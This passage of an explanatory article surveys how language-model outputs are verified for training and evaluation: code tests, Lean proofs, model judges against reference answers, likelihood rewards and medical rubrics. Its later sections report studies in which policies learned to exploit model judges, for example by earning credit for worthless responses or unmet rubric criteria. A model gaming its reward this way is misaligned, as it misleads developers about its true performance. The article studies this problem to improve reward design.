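OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark, as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Five engineers reviewed each suspicious task. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, they most often chose weak tests, which let incomplete fixes pass, as the main problem. A review by AI agents with a final human check gave a figure of 4.1%.

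### Tests written by models

Because people write tests slowly, developers increasingly have models write them. These tests often reject correct repairs. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWEPatchTest*, had 12 coding agents write tests for 619 tasks and ran the tests on 82,579 patches. These are three of the results:

| Model that wrote the tests | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches accepted |
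|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.6% | 50.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.9% | 66.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.1% | 76.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's tests caught the most wrong patches but accepted only half of the correct ones. They reproduced the original bug and judged every patch correctly on just 9.2% of the tasks, the best result of the 12. A patch counts as correct if it passes the benchmark's official tests, so some disagreements may come from errors in those tests. Lu and colleagues tried to limit such errors by removing tasks with weak or overly specific tests.

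*Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) reports even higher rejection rates. Before revision, model-written tests rejected 68.0% of one solver's correct patches and 80.9% of another's, often because they required details of the known solution. Revising the tests lowered these rates to 34.0% and 48.9% but raised the share of wrong patches accepted by 16 to 18 percentage points. The figures come from 30 tasks whose tests had needed revision, so they probably overstate the problem for typical tasks. They also depend on another model's judgment of which patches were correct.

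How often tests produce false positives depends on who writes them and what they are based on. A test suite that covers only a few cases accepts incorrect solutions, while one modeled closely on a single solution rejects other valid ones.

### How Lean checks a proof

A proof can cover infinitely many inputs, whereas tests cover a limited number. Lean is a programming language in which people and models can write mathematical statements and proofs. A small part of Lean, the kernel, checks that a proof follows from Lean's rules and from the definitions and theorems in its library. The kernel doesn't compare the proof with a reference, so it can accept two valid proofs of the same theorem that use entirely different ideas.

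In principle, someone could prove that a program returns the largest number in every possible list, but they would first have to define "largest" formally. Suppose they require the result to be at least as large as every number in the list but forget to require that it be in the list. A program that adds up the numbers, ignoring minus signs, always meets this definition, and the kernel would accept a proof that it does, even though the program returns 16 for the list 3, 9, 4.

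Lean's kernel can verify that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement expresses what its author meant. Lean's conventions make mistakes in the statement easy to overlook. For example, with natural numbers, 2 − 3 equals 0 because subtraction stops at zero, and 2 divided by 0 is also 0.

The software around the kernel can also fail. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports that a bug in older versions of Lean let at least three invalid proofs by one model appear to pass. Lean's developers have since fixed the bug.

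### Statements that miss their meaning

Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on five widely used collections of formal problems and their later versions, about 10,000 statements in all. The checks raised 4,833 warnings. In 398 cases they proved that something was wrong, for example by finding a counterexample or showing that the conditions contradicted one another. Half of these cases came from one collection that introduced unproved assumptions. The same problem may appear in several versions, and a warning may be a false alarm, so these counts are not error rates.

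Such defects can raise or lower scores. A statement that leaves out part of the problem may be too easy to prove, while a false statement cannot be proved at all. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements that could not be proved as written. One model then solved three of the corrected versions and another solved two. Neither had solved any of the originals.

In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) examined how well models translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. Lean accepted 87.2% of one agent's translations as well-formed, but two model judges considered only 57.7% faithful to the text. Three people reviewed the 67 well-formed translations that the judges had rejected, and the majority agreed that 54 were unfaithful.

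One of these concerns a set of square matrices that contains the product of any two of its members and the inverse of each member. The textbook concludes that the set contains the identity matrix. But Lean's library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix. A set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets the formal conditions but does not contain the identity matrix, so the formal statement is false. The three reviewers scored this translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10 for faithfulness.

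The study's four reviewers had graduate training in mathematics or computer science, and two of them were among its authors. On 59 randomly chosen problems translated by another system, pairs of reviewers agreed in 75.9% to 91.1% of cases. On 69 translations that a model judge had rejected, they agreed in 69.6% to 74.6%, with a kappa between 0.12 and 0.27. Kappa is low partly because most of these translations were unfaithful, which makes chance agreement high. These translations were also harder than average. Still, the reviewers disagreed about roughly a quarter of them, even though the mathematics was not in dispute.

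Part of the disagreement concerns what "faithful" means. Zhao, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *FYAN*, rechecked 150 formal statements that experts had labeled consistent with the text. They required each statement to restate the text with only obvious changes of form:

| Result of the recheck | Statements |
|---|---|
| Restates the text | 94 |
| Equivalent only after further argument | 36 |
| Relies on a reading or assumption not in the text | 12 |
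| Not equivalent | 8 |

The formal statement of one exercise includes the assumption that a space has finitely many dimensions. This assumption isn't in the exercise, but it holds throughout the textbook. The experts accepted the statement and Zhao and colleagues rejected it, and either decision is defensible. The eight non-equivalent statements are clearer errors. In one of them, the conditions contradict each other, so the theorem is true only because nothing can satisfy them.

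### A judgement made once

Running a program or checking a proof still relies on human judgement. Someone has to decide what the program should do or what the theorem should state, and the test or formal statement records that decision.

Writing a test suite or formal statement takes judgement, but that judgement is made once and anyone can inspect it. The same test suite or statement can then score millions of answers, whereas a model judge makes a new judgement about each answer. Correcting an error once improves every later score. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the rewards that the tests were giving to wrong programs. Zhao and colleagues finalize the formal statement before the proof search begins, so that the prover can't change the task. A surprisingly easy proof can also expose a faulty statement. Ammanamanchi and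 colleagues recount that an AI system's solution to a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős proved a formal version that was weaker than he had intended.

This argument is strong for tests and statements that many people use and check. But inspection can miss a lot. SWE-bench Verified had flaws even though three experts had reviewed every task. The argument is also weaker when a model writes a new test or statement for each task, because the model then makes a new judgement each time.

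Automatic checks of the statement can help, for example by comparing it with a trusted formal version if someone has already written one. Proving that the two versions imply each other is not enough, because any two provable statements do, as Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues (2026) explain in *SemantEq*. For instance, "5 is prime" and "the square root of 2 is irrational" imply each other. The paper's method therefore accepts a proof only if it turns one statement into the other through permitted steps, such as rearranging the conditions. It accepted none of 104 non-equivalent pairs and, at best, 330 of 407 equivalent ones. It can't detect a mistake that both versions share, so a person still has to compare the trusted version with the original text.

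## A short factual answer, compared with a reference by a model

A computer can run a program or check a proof, but it can't run the answer to "Is quantum physics deterministic?" Xiao, Xu and Cao (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward*, use this question to show how string matching fails. The reference answer is "No", and the first three responses below are their examples:

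| Response | Identical to "No" | Contains the word "no" | Means "No" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | yes | yes | yes |
| Quantum physics is not deterministic. | no | no | yes |
| No, quantum physics is not deterministic; it is probabilistic. | no | yes | yes |
| There is no doubt that it is. | no | yes | no |

An exact-match rule accepts only the bare "No". A looser rule that searches for the word "no" still rejects "Quantum physics is not deterministic", and it accepts "There is no doubt that it is", which means the opposite. For such answers, developers often use a model to judge whether the response means the same as the reference.

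The judge checks whether a response matches the reference, not whether the reference is true. Some physicists defend deterministic interpretations of quantum mechanics, but a response that agreed with them would be marked wrong here because it contradicts the reference.

### What the judge reads and returns

The judge usually receives the question, the reference answer and the final answer from the response, and it returns 1 or 0. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the question asks for an angle, the reference is π/4 and the response is 45°. A rule-based checker rejected the response. A small reasoning model, acting as judge, converted the angle to radians (45 × π/180 = π/4) and returned 1.

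A judge sometimes needs to see the question to decide whether an answer matches the reference. Zhao, Shi and Shi (2026) note in *AutoVerifier* that whether 1 + 3.14 counts as equal to 1 + π may depend on the question and the scoring criterion. Huang and colleagues nevertheless left the question out when they used untrained models as judges, because these models tended to overthink the comparison. *AutoVerifier* turns a judge's recurring errors into written rules, and adopts a rule only if replaying earlier cases reveals no new errors.

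### Why a reference makes judging easier

With a reference, the judge only has to compare two answers. A model that can't give the date of a treaty can still match "in 1648" to "1648". Without a reference, it has to supply the correct date itself or find a mistake in the reasoning. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025) considers judging without a reference as difficult as finding the first error in a solution.

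Judging without a reference also gets harder as the answers improve. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that worked this way. The share of wrong answers it rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing the answers became stronger. It also rejected 49.0% of the right answers to the hardest quarter of the problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter.

Su and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and GPT-4o judge answers against references written by experts. The two models agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa above 0.86 for school mathematics and above 0.88 for college subjects. Taking the majority of several Qwen verdicts made little difference, so the researchers used a single verdict from then on.

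Two models can agree because they make the same mistakes. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, the errors of nine leading judges overlapped so much that their nine votes were about as informative as two independent votes. Agreement with people is better evidence, and it was also high. In Huang and colleagues' study, two people checked 1,000 of GPT-4o's verdicts, and the average kappa between each person and the model was 0.93 overall and 0.91 on the science questions.

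### Exam questions without the options

Su and colleagues wanted to extend reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to subjects such as medicine, chemistry, psychology, economics and education. By their count, only 60.3% of the mathematics problems in their examination data had a single numerical answer that rules could check. The share was 45.4% for questions drawn from many subjects.

Su and colleagues used two collections of Chinese examination questions, which they translated into English. One contains 773,000 school mathematics problems. Its reference answers average 34 to 54 words, depending on the school level, because many include reasoning or cover several sub-questions. The other contains 638,000 college-level questions from at least 48 subjects. These were multiple-choice questions, which they turned into open questions by removing the wrong options. This may have made some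 ambiguous, since a question that asks which of four statements is true can have many right answers without the statements.

The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, trained on 30,000 questions from each collection. The table shows the percentage of test questions answered correctly by that model and by two larger ones:

| Model | School mathematics | College subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 43.4 | 15.0 |
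| Qwen2.5-7B, trained to reproduce the references | 45.7 | 23.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, rewarded if the response contains the reference | 57.2 | 24.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 47.4 | 22.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 26.6 | 21.7 |

A model judge gave better results in mathematics than the rule, but the judge's size mattered. The policy reached 62.7% when the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model judged its answers and 58.8% when an untrained 7-billion-parameter model did. To get a good judge that needed less compute, Su and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 160,000 of the large model's verdicts. The judged responses came from a policy still in training, so they varied in quality and were often untidy. Policies trained with this smaller judge outperformed both of the larger models in the table.

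Su and colleagues also compared binary and graded rewards. Their graded reward is roughly the probability that the judge assigns to the verdict "1". If the judge assigns "1" a probability of 0.8 and returns that verdict, the binary reward is 1 and the graded reward is 0.8. The graded reward therefore reflects how sure the judge is, not how much of the answer is right. A half-right answer and a fully right answer in unusual words might both score 0.5.

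They report that graded rewards from a model judge scaled better with data than binary rewards from a rule, especially when the references were unstructured. This comparison changes both the checker and the grading, so it doesn't show how much the grading contributed. When a rule gave graded rewards, based on the share of words that the response and the reference had in common, the policy's score in mathematics fell from 43.4% before training to 41.7%.

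The test results are also open to doubt because Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which graded the tests, had either supplied the rewards directly or taught the smaller judge. A policy that learned to exploit one of its errors could have raised its test scores as well as its rewards.

### A judge for the answers that rules reject

Huang and colleagues studied both kinds of checker on mathematics problems, before and during training. They collected 8,000 responses to problems from four training sets and used GPT-4o's verdicts as the standard. They report precision (the share of accepted answers that are right) and recall (the share of right answers that the checker accepts).

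Three widely used rule-based checkers had a precision of about 99% or more. Huang and colleagues give their average recall as 86%, but this is the figure for the simplest of the three, which mostly compares text, and the other two had higher recall. Recall was much lower for all three on general science questions, between 35% and 58%. It also fell when stronger models wrote the answers, because those models solved more of the problems whose answers are hard to match by rule.

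To recover the missed answers, they built a hybrid checker in which, as in TinyV, a model judges only the answers that the rules reject. The judge was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with no special training. On problems from DeepScaleR, a large collection of mathematics problems, the hybrid raised recall from 93.5% to 96.8% but lowered precision from 99.5% to 98.6%.

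They then trained Qwen2.5-7B on DeepScaleR. Its average score on six mathematics benchmarks was 41.0% before training, 55.0% after training with rules alone and 57.3% after training with the hybrid checker. Training with the hybrid took 25.7% longer, but giving the rules-only run more computation did not close the 2.3-point gap.

### A more accurate judge that failed in training

To improve the judge, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the same small model on about 20,000 of its own written judgements that agreed with GPT-4o. On the answers that the rules had rejected, its average precision rose from 68% to 73% and its recall from 49% to 62%. Part of the gain may have come from the prompt, which included the question only for the fine-tuned judge.

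During training, GPT-4o regularly graded the policy's answers to 1,000 training questions. These grades gave an "oracle" reward for checking whether the judge's rewards were still justified. With the rules alone and with the untrained judge, the training reward and the oracle reward stayed close. With the fine-tuned judge, the training reward jumped after about 450 steps while the oracle reward did not, and the oracle reward later fell steeply because the policy had learned to exploit the judge. Even the policy's best checkpoint scored 55.6%, barely above the result with rules alone.

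The same judge did more damage on other data:

| Training data and test | Rules alone | Rules and fine-tuned judge |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, six mathematics benchmarks | 55.0 | 55.6 |
| Skywork-OR1, six mathematics benchmarks | 58.7 | 55.5 |
| WebInstruct-Verified, graduate-level science questions | 41.4 | 35.9 |

On the science questions, the policy had scored 36.4% before any training, so the fine-tuned judge left it slightly worse than it started.

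Model judges can accept responses that contain no answer. This weakness hardly affects a judge's score on a fixed set of examples, because those examples are ordinary attempts to answer the question. If all 2,000 test responses contain an answer, a judge that would accept any response without one loses no points. But a policy in training keeps producing new kinds of response, and the update reinforces whichever ones earn a reward.

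Suppose the policy writes seven honest answers, of which the judge accepts two, and one worthless response of a kind that the judge always accepts. The worthless response gets an advantage of +1.29, while the seven honest answers average −0.18. The update therefore favors the worthless response over the honest answers on average, and that kind of response becomes more common in later groups.

However, high accuracy on fixed examples doesn't make a judge unsafe. General-Verifier, another fine-tuned judge, was more accurate than the one that failed, with 90% precision and 86% recall on the answers that rules had rejected. Used in a hybrid checker, it raised the score from 58.7% to 60.6% on the Skywork-OR1 data and from 41.4% to 45.0% on the science questions. Test accuracy doesn't measure how a judge responds to inputs that the test leaves out.

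A successful training run is also limited evidence. The untrained judge had the same weakness, and Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was not strong enough to exploit it. Chance can affect the outcome too. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, training against one binary judge collapsed in 5 of 10 runs with different random seeds.

### Judges that return only a verdict

Huang and colleagues' earlier judges were all generative, meaning that they wrote out an analysis before the verdict. The researchers also tested a discriminative judge, which returns the verdict directly. They used the 3-billion-parameter model from *xVerify* in the same hybrid arrangement on DeepScaleR. The gap between its rewards and the oracle's never exceeded 0.004 and did not grow. The policy's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose to 21.7% by the end of training, compared with 20.4% for the best checkpoint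 with the untrained generative judge.

Huang and colleagues offer two explanations. A response can lead a generative judge to the wrong verdict by influencing its written analysis, but a discriminative judge writes none. Training only to separate right from wrong answers may also teach a judge to ignore irrelevant features of the text. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate them, because *xVerify* was also twice the size of the judge that failed and had different training data. Size alone probably isn't the reason, since a half-billion-parameter version was about as hard to fool in their separate tests.

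The judge that Su and colleagues trained also returns only 0 or 1. They call it generative because a language model produces the digit, but the judge writes no analysis that a response could influence, so it is closer to what Huang and colleagues call discriminative.

Huang and colleagues recommend using rules wherever they have both high precision and high recall, and elsewhere a hybrid checker with a discriminative judge as its model part. Their oracle check is also useful because it exposed the problem while the training reward was still rising, but it requires a second judge that the policy hasn't learned to exploit.

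### Rewarding the probability of the reference answer

Another approach avoids the judge altogether. The policy already assigns a probability to every possible answer, including the reference. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, use this probability as the reward in a method called VeriFree. The policy writes its reasoning, a program puts the reference answer where the policy's own answer would go, and the policy computes how likely it was to write that text:

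reward = P(reference answer | question, reasoning)

The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the words or parts of words that the model writes one at a time. Computing it takes one pass through the model, with no second model in memory.

If only one text counts as right, this reward equals exact match on average. Suppose that after a given chain of reasoning, the policy would write the reference answer 30% of the time. Exact match gives 1 in those cases and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.3, while VeriFree gives 0.3 every time. VeriFree's reward therefore doesn't depend on which answer the policy happens to write, and Zhou and colleagues prove that this can reduce the random variation in the updates but never increase it.

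In the paper that introduced VeriFree, it did about as well as a model judge. Qwen3 models of three sizes were trained on 61,000 questions from many subjects, once with VeriFree and once with General-Verifier as the judge. On MMLU-Pro, the largest model scored 67.2% with VeriFree and 65.9% with the judge, and the smallest scored 46.9% with VeriFree and 47.0% with the judge.

The equality with exact match no longer helps when an answer has several correct wordings. Suppose the reference is "No" and the policy writes two pieces of reasoning about quantum physics. The table shows how likely each is to lead to the different answers:

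| Reasoning | "No" | Right answer in other words | Wrong answer | VeriFree reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, leading to a full sentence | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Muddled, leading to a single word | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A perfect judge would give the sound reasoning an average score of 0.95 and the muddled reasoning 0.50. VeriFree scores the muddled reasoning higher because correct answers worded differently from the reference get zero.

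However, VeriFree can help a policy that never writes the exact reference and so learns nothing from a strict matching rule. Its update also raises the probability of the reference text, in proportion to the reward, so the policy can learn the expected wording without first producing it by chance.

Zhou and colleagues tested how much the missing paraphrases matter by adding equivalent forms of the reference answers to a set of mathematics problems. This improved the results only slightly. The effect could be larger for prose answers, which can be worded in many more ways than a number or formula. Zhou and colleagues had also restricted their main training set to references of fewer than seven tokens, which limits the problem.

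### Averages instead of products

*RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) is less sensitive to wording because it averages the reference's token probabilities instead of multiplying them. In the paper's example, the three tokens of a reference have probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9 after one response and 0.05, 0.7 and 0.9 after another. The products are 0.006 and 0.032, a fivefold difference caused by one unlikely token, which might be a synonym of the word the policy preferred. The averages are 0.54 and 0.55.

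The average can be too high, because a single word can decide the meaning. Suppose the reference is "is not deterministic" and the policy gives its three words probabilities of 0.99, 0.01 and 0.99. The low probability for "not" shows that the policy favors the opposite answer, yet the average is 0.66. Yu and colleagues reduce this problem by subtracting the score that the reference gets without any reasoning, so only the improvement from the reasoning counts. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a more targeted remedy, which gives more weight to tokens whose probability varies most across responses.

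To check the reward itself, Yu and colleagues had people mark eight responses to each of 100 questions, then measured how often a right response scored higher than a wrong one to the same question, where 0.5 is chance. On general questions, a rule-based checker reached 0.61 and General-Verifier 0.69, and the average probability did at least 20% better than General-Verifier. This measure somewhat favors graded scores, because a checker that returns only 0 or 1 often gives both responses the same score.

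The gains in training were smaller. Averaged over seven benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B scored 53.6% with RLPR, 52.6% with rules, 52.0% with General-Verifier and 49.4% with VeriFree. Yu and colleagues ran VeriFree themselves, on a model that VeriFree's developers had not used, so the lower score may partly reflect the settings.

Xiao and colleagues address paraphrases more directly by scoring the answer that the policy actually wrote. Their reward asks how likely the reference is after the kinds of reasoning that tend to produce this answer:

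reward for answer a = Σ P(a | reasoning) × P(reference | reasoning) / Σ P(a | reasoning)

The sums run over all the reasoning that the policy wrote for the question. Suppose there are two pieces:

| Reasoning | "No" | "It is not" | "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Flawed | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

With "No" as the reference, "It is not" earns (0.60 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.05) / 0.65 = 0.28, "No" earns 0.26, and "Yes" earns 0.08. The paraphrase "It is not" gets full credit because it comes from the same reasoning as the reference. This reward's average over all the answers the policy might write still equals the average exact-match reward.

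It can also reward wrong answers that are easy to confuse with the right one. One training question was how many multiples of 7 below 1,000 end in the digit 3. The correct answer, 14, scored 0.752, and 13 scored 0.313. A competent judge would give 13 a score of 0, because a counting question has only one right answer, but Xiao and colleagues treat the score as sensible credit for a close number.

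### When the reference gets longer

Rewards that multiply the probabilities of the reference's tokens shrink toward zero as the reference gets longer. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a six-token reference has a probability of 0.53 and a hundred-token reference about 0.00003. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) found that, for this reason, the policy learned almost nothing from VeriFree's reward on long answers.

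Taking the logarithm of the probability avoids vanishingly small numbers. If one piece of reasoning makes the reference a hundred times as likely as another does, the two log-probabilities differ by about 4.6, however small the probabilities are. Of the rewards that Kwiatkowski and colleagues compared, only those based on log-probability worked for both short and long answers. On short mathematical answers, they performed as well as or better than the usual 0/1 reward.

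On long answers, they only matched ordinary training on the reference text. The policy's reasoning became very short early in training and stayed that way, so the method had stopped teaching it to reason. Attempts to preserve the reasoning, for example by rewarding its length, made the results worse.

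## Medical advice, graded with a rubric

A stored reference answer works for grading a short fact, but it can't represent every good reply to a worried parent's medical question. Good replies may make their points in any order, and some points are right or wrong while others are a matter of judgement. A rubric lists weighted criteria written for the question. A judge, usually a language model, marks each criterion as met or not met, and a formula turns the marks into a score.

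Suppose a parent asks what to do about a four-year-old who has had a fever of 39 °C since the morning. The rubric might contain four criteria, one of which deducts points if the answer recommends aspirin, because aspirin is linked to a rare but dangerous illness in feverish children.

| Criterion | Points | Kind | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names at least two warning signs that need urgent care | +5 | objective | met: +5 | not met: 0 |
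| Says that the dose of paracetamol depends on the child's weight | +3 | objective | met: +3 | met: +3 |
| Is calm without playing down the risk | +2 | subjective | met: +2 | not met: 0 |
| Recommends aspirin | −6 | objective | met: −6 | not met: 0 |
| Total | | | 4 | 3 |

The score is the total divided by the sum of the positive points, which is 10. Answer A therefore scores 0.4 and answer B scores 0.3.

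Competent readers would agree on whether an answer recommends aspirin, but they might disagree about its tone. The tone criterion is worth only 2 points, yet it can determine which answer scores higher. A judge who found answer A too casual would give it 0.2, below B's 0.3.

The weights can also decide which answer wins. Many doctors would prefer B, since A recommends a drug that could harm the child. If the penalty for recommending aspirin were 8 points instead of 6, A would score 0.2 and B would win. Whether an answer recommends aspirin is a fact about its text, but whoever wrote the rubric had to judge how large the penalty should be.

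### How far physicians agree in HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, uses this formula. Its criteria were written by 262 physicians in 60 countries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. There are 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. Language models wrote most of the conversations, as *ClinConsensus* (2026), a similar Chinese benchmark, points out. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and GPT-4.1 is used to grade whether an answer meets it.

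To test this grader, OpenAI had physicians mark some of the same answers. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analyzed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, where a case is one criterion applied to one answer. Nearly all cases had two raters, and the raters disagreed on 22.5% of them. The physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met, so they would often have agreed by chance. Kappa, which corrects for this, is only about 0.36, assuming exactly two raters per case.

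The usual measure for the model grader is macro F1. An F1 score combines precision and recall, and macro F1 averages the F1 for "met" with the F1 for "not met". A grader that always answered "met" would match 77% of the verdicts but have a macro F1 of only about 0.44.

GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 for agreement with physicians. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI-written medical summaries, repeated the test on 3,000 cases and got 0.707. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports 0.698 for Gemma-4-31B, a smaller open model, and 0.672 for each physician compared with the others. The models therefore agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a range of 55% to 75% from OpenAI's paper for both kinds of agreement. That range probably refers to a stricter measure than raw agreement, which was higher.

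One might expect physicians to disagree most where medicine itself is uncertain, but they didn't. A separate group process had sorted some of the conversations by their kind of uncertainty:

| Conversation | Cases on which physicians disagreed |
|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 13.2% |
| Medical uncertainty only | 13.4% |
| Missing or ambiguous information | 28.0% |

When a user doesn't mention an age or a current medication, each physician may imagine a different patient. More detailed questions could therefore remove some of the disagreement, but not most of it, because these categories explain only about 3% of the variation. Differences between individual physicians, such as how strictly they grade, account for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. No physician saw the same case twice, so nobody knows how much of the remaining variation comes from individual physicians being inconsistent.

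These figures cover only 34 criteria that apply to many conversations, such as whether the answer asks for missing context. Most HealthBench criteria apply to a single conversation, including 85% of those in the part of the benchmark that *Does the Citation Matter?* used. Physicians may agree more on these, since it is easier to check whether an answer names a particular drug than whether it hedges appropriately, but the data don't show whether they do.

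### Training on rubrics

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used rubric scores to train a model. Writing rubrics by hand for tens of thousands of questions would be expensive, so they had language models do it. For each of about 20,000 medical questions, GPT-4o wrote a list of criteria from the question and a reference answer, 7.5 criteria on average, and labeled each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. Another model, o3-mini, did the same for about 20,000 science questions.

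One of the medical questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis should get in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 to avoid overcorrection. The rubric lists both the formula and the recommendation of 150 as essential. Both criteria are equally easy to check, although the formula is arithmetic and the starting dose is a judgment about what is prudent, so another physician might choose a different one.

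Gunjal and colleagues compared two ways of turning the criteria into a reward. In explicit aggregation, the judge marks each criterion separately and a formula adds up the weights:

reward = sum of the weights of the criteria met / sum of all weights

Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9. Pitfalls are supposed to be worded positively, as in "avoids misinformation", so an answer earns points by avoiding them. The bicarbonate rubric has two essential criteria, three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, for a total weight of 5.3. An answer that met everything except the recommended dose would still score 4.3/5.3, or 0.81.

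In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric, decides how to weigh the criteria, and gives the answer a single rating from 1 to 10. This method produced the better policy overall, though explicit aggregation is easier to inspect.

In their ICLR 2026 paper, Gunjal and colleagues emphasize the comparison with direct Likert scoring, in which the judge gives a rating from 1 to 10 without a rubric. They report relative improvements over that method of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. A relative improvement of 31% would raise a score of 20% to about 26%.

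A further experiment shows where the gain comes from. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested it on 1,000 others:

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Rating from 1 to 10 by a judge that sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
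| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

The best rubric method beat the plain rating by 12 points, but a judge given a reference answer and no rubric closed 7.8 points of that gap. Much of the advantage therefore comes from telling the judge what a good answer contains, and a rubric is one way to do that. The physicians' rubrics did no better than the model's.

The rubric weights contributed little. In another comparison, training with the full rubrics gave a score of 37.2%, and removing the importance labels gave 38.8%. Removing the pitfalls left the score at 37.2%, while keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%.

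GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training rewards and graded the HealthBench results, so those gains may be inflated. Su and colleagues' tests also used one model for both roles. The GPQA-Diamond scores are less likely to be inflated in this way because the questions have answer keys.

### When the judge credits a criterion that isn't met

A later study from the same company, Scale AI, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), used GPT-4o-mini as its example of a weak judge. The paper distinguishes two ways a rubric reward can fail. The judge may credit a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, or it may apply the rubric correctly when the rubric itself favors a worse answer.

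To detect the first failure, they compared the training judge with a panel of three stronger models: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. All of them applied the same rubrics to the same answers. The table shows how two candidate judges compared with the panel's majority before training:

| Judge and field | Same verdict | Credits an unmet criterion | Rejects a met criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
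| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |

The paper calls the last two columns false positive and false negative rates, but they are shares of all verdicts. The share of unmet criteria that a judge wrongly credits is therefore higher than the false positive column shows. The panel found that the untrained model missed roughly 70% to 75% of the rubric's criteria, so GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about 14% of the unmet criteria in medicine and 28% in science.

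Mahmoud and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with each judge in each field. Every 25 steps, they looked at the criteria that the judge had newly begun to credit and calculated what share of them the whole panel rejected:

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | stayed between 15% and 21% | stayed between 19% and 28% |

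Even a policy that learned nothing would receive some false new credits, because its answers vary between checkpoints and the judge makes mistakes in grading them. The rise in false new credits under the weak judge is therefore better evidence of exploitation than their level. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise, so the problem was not specific to a small model.

In the medical run with the weak judge, the training reward kept climbing to the end, but the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then slipped to 0.36. The HealthBench score, graded by GPT-4.1, similarly rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450. With the strong judge, it reached 0.319 and hardly declined. The policy trained with the weak judge still ended better than it started, which suggests that the gains in *Rubrics as Rewards* were at least partly real.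 However, each configuration had only one training run.

The false credits, 53,447 in all, fell into three types of similar size. The fever rubric can illustrate them:

- The answer meets part of a criterion, for example by naming one warning sign instead of two (36.0%).
- The judge reads something into the answer, as when "give the right dose" counts as saying that the dose depends on weight (34.6%).
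- The answer is on the right topic but makes a different point, for example that paracetamol lowers a fever (29.4%).

GPT-4o-mini produced about seven times as many false credits as GPT-OSS-120B, in almost the same proportions. On ordinary answers before training, it had made only two to four times as many. The judges also looked fairly close when compared with human experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each field. GPT-4o-mini had a macro F1 of 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, against about 80 for GPT-OSS-120B. As with the fine-tuned judge in Huang and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on a fixed set of answers poorly predicted what would happen in training.

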